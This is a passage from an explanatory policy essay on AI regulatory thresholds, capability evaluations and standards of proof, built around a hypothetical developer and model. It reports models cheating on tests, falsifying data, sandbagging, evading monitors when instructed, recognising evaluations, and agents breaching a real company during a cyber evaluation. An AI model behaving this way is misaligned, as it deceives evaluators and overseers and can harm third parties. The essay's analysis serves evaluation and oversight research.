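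That advice is now outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and run-time computing have both become relatively more important. An introductory passage of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts the computation in every activity intended to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If Alder used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, its model would exceed 10²⁶ under the EU's approach but not if only pre-training counted.

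Distillation is harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce training examples for a smaller "student". Suppose Alder uses Larch to train Sapling, which has 50 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Sapling's total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of Larch's and below both thresholds. A student like this can be nearly as capable as its teacher, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. The EU's broad count would add the operations Larch used to write the examples, but the passage does not mention those used to train Larch.

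The total excludes compute used at run time. For example, the ten tries that the evaluator allowed Larch at each network did not change its training compute. Hooker cites an estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that improvements made after pre-training can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

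How much further this can go is unclear. Heim and Koessler doubted that such improvements would let a model catch up with others that had used orders of magnitude more training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are not measurements. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual run-time compute. It also explains that regulators can't simply add run-time compute to the total, because the total would then depend on how people use the model. A customer who let Sapling work on one problem for a week could push it over a threshold that Alder had never crossed.

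Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker's account of what compute thresholds miss. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that California's threshold would not catch DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar American models. CAISI's finding is evidence of weak safeguards more than of strong capabilities, but it shows that a model below the threshold can still be worrying. In August 2026, Johnson reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were growing more concerned about cheaper, more efficient models.

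Yet compute thresholds have survived. Ansari rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but still recommends compute as a preliminary screen, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed. The remaining disagreement seems to be about which mistakes are acceptable in a first filter. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses never reaches those tests, so calling compute "only" a filter is a weak defence.

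### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. Its legal category is models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this category. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then present evidence that the model does not pose systemic risk. A model like the largest Llama 3.1 would be a good candidate for exemption if released today, because its training compute is nearly four times the threshold but its capabilities are far behind those of the best models. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the model stays in the category if the evidence is inconclusive.

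Below 10²⁵, the burden is on the Commission, which can designate a model as posing systemic risk after considering factors such as its size, training data, capabilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. Fenwick points out that distillation may not be an effective way to escape, because the Act also allows classification by benchmarks. The Commission could designate Sapling, for example, but it would have to notice Sapling first, because Alder has no duty to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold.

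Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced" as relative to the current frontier, which implies that the Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. If it does, it will depend even more on designation to cover the small models that matter.

### Revenue and spending

California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ FLOP of compute and $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, focused on models that cost $100 million or more to train, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*.

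Unlike compute, revenue is a fact about the developer, so a rule based on revenue alone would have the clear advantage of covering everything Alder makes, including Sapling. A regulator could also find the figure in Alder's accounts. But the rule would not cover a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale, however capable its first model was.

Requiring both enough revenue and enough compute protects small companies, but it exempts every developer that either condition alone would exempt. The new laboratory is exempt because it has no revenue, and a rich company that trains only models of Sapling's size is exempt because it has not used enough compute. A rule that applied when either condition was met would cover both, along with many companies whose models are of no interest.

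A spending threshold becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They cite research in which the compute a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, then after 2.1 years $100 million pays for a model that would have cost about $2 billion at the start. Universities would stay below such a threshold, but some very capable models would soon fall below it too.

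### Measured capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs tighter security or limits on deployment. These thresholds are mostly described in words. For example, OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Someone has to define each part of that description before it can be used as a test. The details below are invented for illustration.

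1. The novices are 200 people with science degrees who have never worked in a laboratory.
2. The task is to grow and purify a harmless virus, which involves some of the same steps as a dangerous one.
3. Half of the novices use a version of the model that does not refuse. The others have only a search engine and textbooks from 2021.
4. The measure is how many people in each group finish within eight weeks.
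5. Help counts as "meaningful" if the model raises the proportion who finish by at least 15 percentage points.

Suppose 10 of the 100 people without the model finish, and 22 of the 100 with it. The difference is 12 points, so the model has not reached the threshold. It would have reached it if the pass mark had been 10 points, or if "meaningful" had meant doubling a novice's chance of success. All three pass marks are reasonable readings of "meaningful", so two developers could adopt identically worded thresholds and come to opposite conclusions about the same model.

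A trial like this takes months, so developers rely heavily on quicker tests. They might give the model 100 questions about laboratory problems, which it can finish in an afternoon, and set the pass mark at 80 because experienced scientists average 80. But such a test measures whether the model answers as well as an expert, not whether it helps a novice, and a model could do one without the other.

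Capability thresholds also reverse a developer's usual incentive to get the highest score it can. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could choose its tests strategically or design a model to do badly on them, and that a deceptive model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If the threshold is 10 networks out of 20 and Alder does its own testing, Alder has a good reason to stop trying for a higher score once Larch has broken into 9.

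### A public or a classified pass mark

Keeping the pass mark secret could stop Alder from aiming for 9. The tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified for a different reason. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists will have no way to know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. This would matter even more under a compulsory rule, because Alder could lose months of sales over a standard it was not allowed to read, while a competitor with the same score went ahead.

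The government can publish the threshold for coverage while keeping its test questions secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that American export controls worked in a similar way for decades. Officials published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, but kept the assessment methods classified.

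The comparison is helpful but inexact, because anyone can read off the length of a key, while "10 out of 20" means very little to a developer that has never seen the 20 networks. The government would probably also have to publish a few sample networks of similar difficulty. Alder could then make a fair guess at Larch's score before the official test, without being able to train Larch on the answers.

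Secrecy can also hide a decision about which models to test. Semafor's *View*, a column fairly relaxed about the secrecy, mentions a Politico report that the White House would vet only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. If the cheaper models are catching up at hacking, that exemption could be a serious mistake, and outsiders can't check it against the criteria because nobody has published them.

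### Estimated risk

A threshold based on risk would address harm directly by specifying how likely and how severe it must be. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of several listed causes. OpenAI's figures for severe harm are far higher, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under California's law and still fall well below OpenAI's figures. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but neither definition gives a figure for how likely the harm must be.

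It would be very hard to set a numerical limit on how much a model may increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose legislators decided to tolerate one additional catastrophe every 10,000 years from a given model. If 100 groups a year would use the model to attempt an attack, it could be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by at most one in a million. If 1,000 groups would try, the limit would be one in ten million. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, and a trial with 200 volunteers could not detect an increase anywhere near that small.

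*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes risk estimates as still highly unreliable. It suggests that developers could use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, choosing capability levels and safety measures that they estimate would keep the risk acceptable. This seems the right use for risk thresholds. A risk estimate is the worst of the four measures for deciding which models the rule covers, because an evaluator needs to know what a model can do before estimating its risk. But legislators who had agreed on a risk threshold of "one in 10,000 years" would at least have a reason to prefer one capability threshold to another, even if their reasoning included some guesses.

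### A cheap filter, then a screening test

A two-stage rule avoids the circularity. Compute or revenue, which Alder knows in advance, determines whether a model must take a short screening test. The result determines whether the model needs the full evaluation. Regulators in other fields already work like this. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and conducts the thorough study only if it does.

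Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them have the dangerous capability. The filter selects 40 models, including 9 of the 10. All 40 take a two-day screening test, and 14 of them, including 8 of the 9, go on to a full evaluation.

| Stage | Models considered | Models sent on | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 200 | 40 | 31 | 1 |
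| Screening test | 40 | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Evaluators spend 16 working weeks on screening and 84 weeks on full evaluations, which take six weeks each. Fully evaluating all 200 models would take 1,200 weeks. But with screening, two dangerous models go on sale without a full evaluation.

The developers of the 31 models that the filter wrongly catches lose two days. These models are large but not especially capable. Some may be old designs, and others may be large because they serve many languages. Hooker notes that each additional language tends to require more compute.

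The filter might wrongly miss Sapling or a specialised biological model. Heim and Koessler say that such biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. According to Hooker, one model exceeded that threshold sixfold without any obvious increase in danger, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the total.

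The six models wrongly flagged at the screening stage are probably ones that know the right answers but can't carry out the task. Passing a quick test does not prove that the risk is high, as Anthropic found in biology. A mistake at this stage is more serious because the developer may wait six weeks for a full evaluation to clear the model.

The screening test may wrongly miss a model whose capability it does not cover, such as a chemistry model if the test covers only hacking. It may also miss a model that needs more elicitation than an evaluator can do in two days. Larch broke into only 2 networks on its first attempt. If the screening test used the same pass mark as the full evaluation, say 8 networks out of 20, Larch would go to market without a full evaluation, although a patient evaluator could have got it to break into 9. The screening mark should therefore be much lower, perhaps a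 single network. Somebody other than Alder should run the test, since Alder benefits from a low score.

The filter should be broad for the same reason. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a compute threshold of 10²⁴, below the frontier, the most cautious option, but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. That warning matters much less when a wrongly caught developer loses two days instead of six weeks. A threshold that low would catch Sapling, at 6 × 10²⁴, though perhaps not the biological model.

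Regulators need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models that the filter still misses. Random checks would be a poor substitute. In the example, testing 10 of the 160 models that the filter let through would give only a 1 in 16 chance of finding the dangerous one. Benchmarks and user reports would be better leads, but most arrive only after a model is released. If the developer has published the model's parameters by then, the regulator can still designate the model but can't get back the copies people have downloaded.

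## Can tests show what a model is able to do?

If Larch breaks into a practice network, the evaluator knows that it can break into that network, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts it was given. To conclude that Larch lacks the ability, the evaluator would have to rule out every other approach a determined user might think of, which nobody can do.

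Detecting a capability is stronger evidence than failing to detect it. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, 50 of which have a dangerous capability. The tests detect it in 40 of those 50 and never give a false alarm. The evaluator can be sure that those 40 models have the capability, but 10 of the other 60, or one in six, have it too. If a less thorough evaluator detects it in only 20 models, those 20 results are just as certain, but 30 of the other 80 models have the capability.

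This is awkward for the proposed rule, because the finding a developer usually hopes for before release is the negative one.

### What better elicitation adds

The earlier estimate of a 5- to 20-fold gain from improvements after pre-training comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and picking the best. They compared these by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

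Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Learning to use tools therefore improved the model's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques improved results more than a fivefold increase would have.

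Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they had little confidence in any single figure. The gains also varied enormously from task to task. One technique improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would, but it brought no gain on many other language tests.

UK AISI has since measured the effect directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers to each problem. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where the 0.3 is in the benchmark's own points. The columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

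| Benchmark | Field | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from answering again |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains in software are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. The large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

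In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a further attempt raised the model's score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. Not all attackers would get such feedback. A hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while somebody growing a virus may wait days to learn of a mistake.

Hacking is also where the extra budget seems to matter most. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a "time horizon" for hacking, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, so an evaluator who stopped at the lower budget would have understated it by a factor of about seven.

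A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. As a rough guide, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. One of UK AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. If an evaluator kept the same budget every year to make the results comparable, the test would probably underestimate models' abilities by more each year.

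Most published research does much less than this. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic evaluations, describes testing without tools or other aids as typical. It also cites a 2024 finding by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, that on some tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

Evaluators can keep raising a model's budget until its score stops rising, at which point a failure starts to be evidence that the model can't do the task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four AI agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks as their budgets grew, but by less and less. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models they tested on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, though, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds on what the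 models can do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets helped models attack systems, though unevenly, and did little to help them investigate attacks.

A score that has levelled off could still rise if someone had a better idea. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents whose job was to improve other AI models. Extra tokens helped on the easier tasks. On harder ones, the agents used them to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. A person who suggested that different strategy might have got a much better result from the same agent. So a levelled-off score is good evidence that extra tokens alone won't improve the result, but weaker evidence that a skilled user couldn't improve it.

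It helps to test a version of the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI let METR (2026) do with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also helps to leave a margin. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a level of capability below the dangerous one, but choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. Suppose regulators consider a 10-hour hacking horizon dangerous, and an evaluator measures 2 hours at the lower budget. That leaves a fivefold margin, but UK AISI's sevenfold gain would raise the horizon to 14 hours.

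### When the test is too easy or the model cheats

Sometimes the tests are not hard enough to find a model's limit. METR found this in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task a model completes half the time, so its figures are not comparable with UK AISI's.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate of Sol's abilities depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts in which Sol cheated.

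| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. It had already warned in May that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the interval around even the lowest estimate extends far above that. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

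A model that cheats can also pass a test without showing the capability the test was meant to measure. If Sol passes a programming test by extracting the hidden answer, an evaluator interested in programming should count that as a failure. An evaluator interested in hacking might count it as a success, since the model found and used a weakness in a computer system.

Despite all this, METR said it did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This was probably a sensible judgement, but the scores came from the developer, and an evaluator who assumes that a model follows the trend will miss one that departs from it.

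METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a firmer basis. It put the model's horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and called the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. That whole interval was well within the range that METR's tasks could measure, which was no longer the case with Sol.

The same thing has happened elsewhere. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its short hacking tasks, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks would take a person up to 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon at the larger budget is partly an extrapolation. According to gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release) that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence"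 for ruling out a higher level of autonomy.

A perfect score can support a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, if the tasks are dangerous enough, but not a finding that it lacks one. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but they then have to check how long people take to do them, and a 40-hour task occupies a skilled programmer for a week.

Meanwhile, they can combine several kinds of evidence, as METR did with Sol. This works best when the methods would go wrong for different reasons. If one company runs five benchmarks with the same prompts and the same small budget, all five could understate what the model can do.

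### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators also have to consider whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

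This shows that the models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. To measure that, researchers mostly read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent.

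In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for all its tests and rates of test awareness were high.

OpenAI found the remarks less often when it replayed real internal coding tasks. Astra made them in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol in 2.8 per cent. Astra also committed 53 per cent fewer of the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI looked only at cases where neither model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. The awareness that Astra put into words therefore probably doesn't fully explain why it behaved better in these tasks.

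Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested, which does not always appear in its reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, notes that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than the previous version, but that other analysis suggested it could often distinguish tests from real use anyway. Counting such mentions therefore gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this awareness on behaviour, including in Sonnet 5, which mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

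Noticing a test matters most for findings about behaviour, because a model that notices may behave better than usual. Noticing does not make it better at hacking, so for findings about capability the worry is that a model might do worse on purpose.

UK AISI has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when prompted to. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed, could do so without being detected by monitors designed to catch it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers could not reliably tell deliberate underperformance from inability. Further training restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

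In those experiments, people had instructed or trained the models to underperform. There is much less evidence that models do so unprompted in capability tests. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found no instances. That is somewhat reassuring, though less so now that OpenAI has shown a model can get past such monitors when told to.

Even a small chance of deliberate underperformance weakens a negative finding. If 10 of the 50 capable models in the invented example underperform without anybody noticing, the tests reveal the capability in four-fifths of the other 40, which is 32 models. Of the 68 models that fail, 18 have the capability, so an evaluator who concludes that a failing model lacks it is wrong more than a quarter of the time, instead of one time in six.

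Further training is the most promising remedy. If honest models improve as well, it can't reliably show whether a model was hiding its ability, but an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why its score was low. If Larch breaks into 9 networks after a little extra training, anyone who could train it that way would have a model that can do the same. The result would overstate the danger only if users could never get the same improvement.

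### From a test score to the world

Even if an evaluator solves all of these problems and gets an accurate score, the test may measure the wrong thing. Models do better than experts on several written tests of laboratory biology, but those results don't show how much the models would help a novice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks that together represent the production of a virus. One group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who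 judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Only 4 of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). On these figures, the models didn't help.

In the more detailed results, however, the group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got more people through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

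The trial was too small for the completion rates of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent to support the view that the danger is exaggerated. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training on how to use them, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture of their work. The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

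The 1.4 figure gives some support to the view that models already give novices dangerous help, but the researchers chose that analysis after the trial, and its interval includes the possibility of no benefit. Participants who used the models more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory.

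The trial shows only that models from mid-2025 probably did not multiply the average novice's chance of success at a typical task by more than about 2.6, and that their scores on written tests poorly predicted how much they helped.

A larger trial could be more informative, but by a standard approximation it would need more than 600 participants at these completion rates to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Recording progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did, also provides more information about each participant and costs less than enlarging the trial. The choice of threshold matters too. The hypothetical trial in the discussion of thresholds required a rise of 15 percentage points, but if only 6.6 per cent of people succeed without help, a model that doubled that rate would add fewer than 7 points.

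In cybersecurity, the gap between tests and real conditions is much smaller. Practice networks lack human defenders, but a model attacks them in much the same way as real ones. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation the month before. The incident showed that such agents could break into a real company, so that conclusion no longer depended on how realistic practice networks were.

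### Which findings are within reach

Tests can show that a model is able to hack. McFadyen and colleagues note that a version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold.

Evaluators can also make some negative findings, if they state the limits of those findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, stopped improving on The Last Ones well short of the end, within a budget of 100 million tokens. An evaluator could report exactly that, and a regulator could reasonably treat the model as less dangerous than one that finishes. Evaluators mostly can't make this kind of finding about the strongest models, because those models either complete the tasks or are still improving when the budget runs out.

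In biology, evaluators can establish what a model knows and how well it answers an expert's questions. With enough time, they can put a rough upper limit on how much a particular set of models helps the average novice. They can't yet show that a new model gives no dangerous help, and Anthropic found that laboratory trials finish too late to settle the question. A trial with novices also doesn't reveal much about what a trained biologist could do with the same model. For a new model, probably nobody knows whether it gives dangerous help, so the decision to deploy it depends on who has the burden of proof.

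Findings about autonomous research are mixed. Evaluators can measure some of the skills involved. For example, success rates on UK AISI's tests of self-replication rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Evaluators can also observe failures, such as agents sticking to a bad strategy. They can reasonably judge from such failures and the general trend that a model is not about to replace a whole research staff, as METR judged of Sol.

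That judgement will get harder as models improve. Research projects last for months, but METR's tasks stop being reliable at 16 hours. The best evidence may be the developer's own records of which work its researchers still have to do themselves.

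## How certain must a finding be?

A higher standard of proof can make releases rarer or more common, depending on which claim has to meet it. If an evaluator needs very strong evidence to conclude that Larch can break into a well-defended network, an unclear result counts as no finding and Alder releases the model. If Alder instead needs very strong evidence that Larch can't do it, the same unclear result prevents the release.

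Suppose an impartial expert looks at all the test results, including the 9 networks out of 20, and puts the probability that Larch has the capability at 30 per cent. The table gives the probability above which a regulator would hold Larch back under each of three standards of proof that American courts use. Courts attach no official percentages to the two stricter standards, so 75 and 95 per cent are only illustrations.

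| Standard of proof | Regulator must prove that Larch has the capability | Alder must prove that Larch lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Hold back above 50% | Hold back above 50% |
| Clear and convincing (say 75%) | Hold back above 75% | Hold back above 25% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (say 95%) | Hold back above 95% | Hold back above 5% |

At 30 per cent, Larch goes on sale under all three standards if the regulator has the burden of proof. If Alder has the burden, Larch goes on sale only under the lowest standard. A law that required "clear and convincing evidence" without saying what the evidence must prove would therefore settle very little. At the lowest standard, the burden decides only exact ties, but it matters more as the standard rises.

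### Three legal standards, and one for drugs

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), and described a standard of proof as dividing the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary dispute over money, the sides share that risk roughly equally, so the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all the risk by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use the middle standard for matters such as fraud and deportation.

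Frank Addington's mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. The Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard for taking away someone's liberty. But it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard in proving someone likely to be dangerous. It required clear and convincing evidence instead.

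Evaluators have much the same problem in biology, where requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt would settle the outcome before anyone ran a test. If Alder had to prove to that standard that Larch gives novices no dangerous help, no strong model would pass. If a regulator had to prove that Larch does give dangerous help, it would probably never block a model.

Who has to prove a finding and how certain the proof must be are separate choices. In *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court considered defendants who claim to be mentally unfit for trial. Because it is hard to tell whether a defendant is faking, a state may make him prove that he is unfit, but that difficulty doesn't justify an especially high standard of proof. An AI model might also underperform on purpose. By the same reasoning, this possibility is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer but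 not, by itself, for demanding near-certainty. A regulator would need some other reason for that, such as the scale of the possible harm. It would also have more freedom than Oklahoma did, because a company has no right to launch a product comparable to a defendant's constitutional right not to stand trial while unfit.

American drug law instead requires the manufacturer to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed for it. It specifies the kind of study and leaves the degree of certainty to the experts. A rule for AI could similarly specify the kind of test, such as 300 attempts at each task by a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with a token budget large enough that its score has stopped rising. Alder would then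 know when it had done enough testing. But AI evaluators have no test nearly as well accepted as the controlled trial, an established method that drug regulators could build on.

### What each mistake costs

In 1968 the American law professor John Kaplan proposed a way to work out how strong the evidence should be. He was writing about criminal trials, but his argument applies equally well to Larch.

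Let p be the probability that Larch has the dangerous capability. Let R be the cost of wrongly releasing it, and W the cost of wrongly holding it back. Releasing Larch is a mistake only if it has the capability, so the expected cost of release is p × R. Holding it back is a mistake only if it lacks the capability, so the expected cost of that is (1 − p) × W. *The Uncertainty of Proof*, an Australian article from 1976, sets out the same comparison for a jury. Holding Larch back is the better choice when

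pR > (1 − p)W,

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If wrongly releasing Larch is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, Larch should be released only if the probability that it has the capability is 1 per cent or less.

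Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, applies this reasoning to regulators' decisions on proposals such as licence applications, mergers and new drugs. A regulator should refuse a proposal that is probably harmless if the possible harm is great and the benefit small, and approve one that is probably harmful if the harm is slight and the benefit large.

Nobody knows R. Suppose that holding Larch back for six weeks costs the public $200 million in lost use. Suppose also that the disaster would cost $200 billion, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. If releasing a model with the capability has a 1 in 10 chance of causing that disaster, R is $20 billion and the threshold is about 1 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, R is $200 million, the same as W, and the threshold is 50 per cent. Experts could easily disagree by that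 much about the chance. The threshold should also differ between capabilities, because a model that helps to spread a disease could do far more damage than one that breaks into networks.

The formula does help explain why a developer's own standard may be too low, even if the developer is honest. Alder would count only its own costs, which might be $600 million in sales lost to competitors during the delay. If Alder is worth $24 billion, it can pay at most that much of the $200 billion in damage, so with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster it expects to pay only $2.4 billion. Its threshold is then 600 / (600 + 2,400), or 20 per cent. At any probability between 1 and 20 per cent, it would be in Alder's interest to release a model that the public would be better off without.

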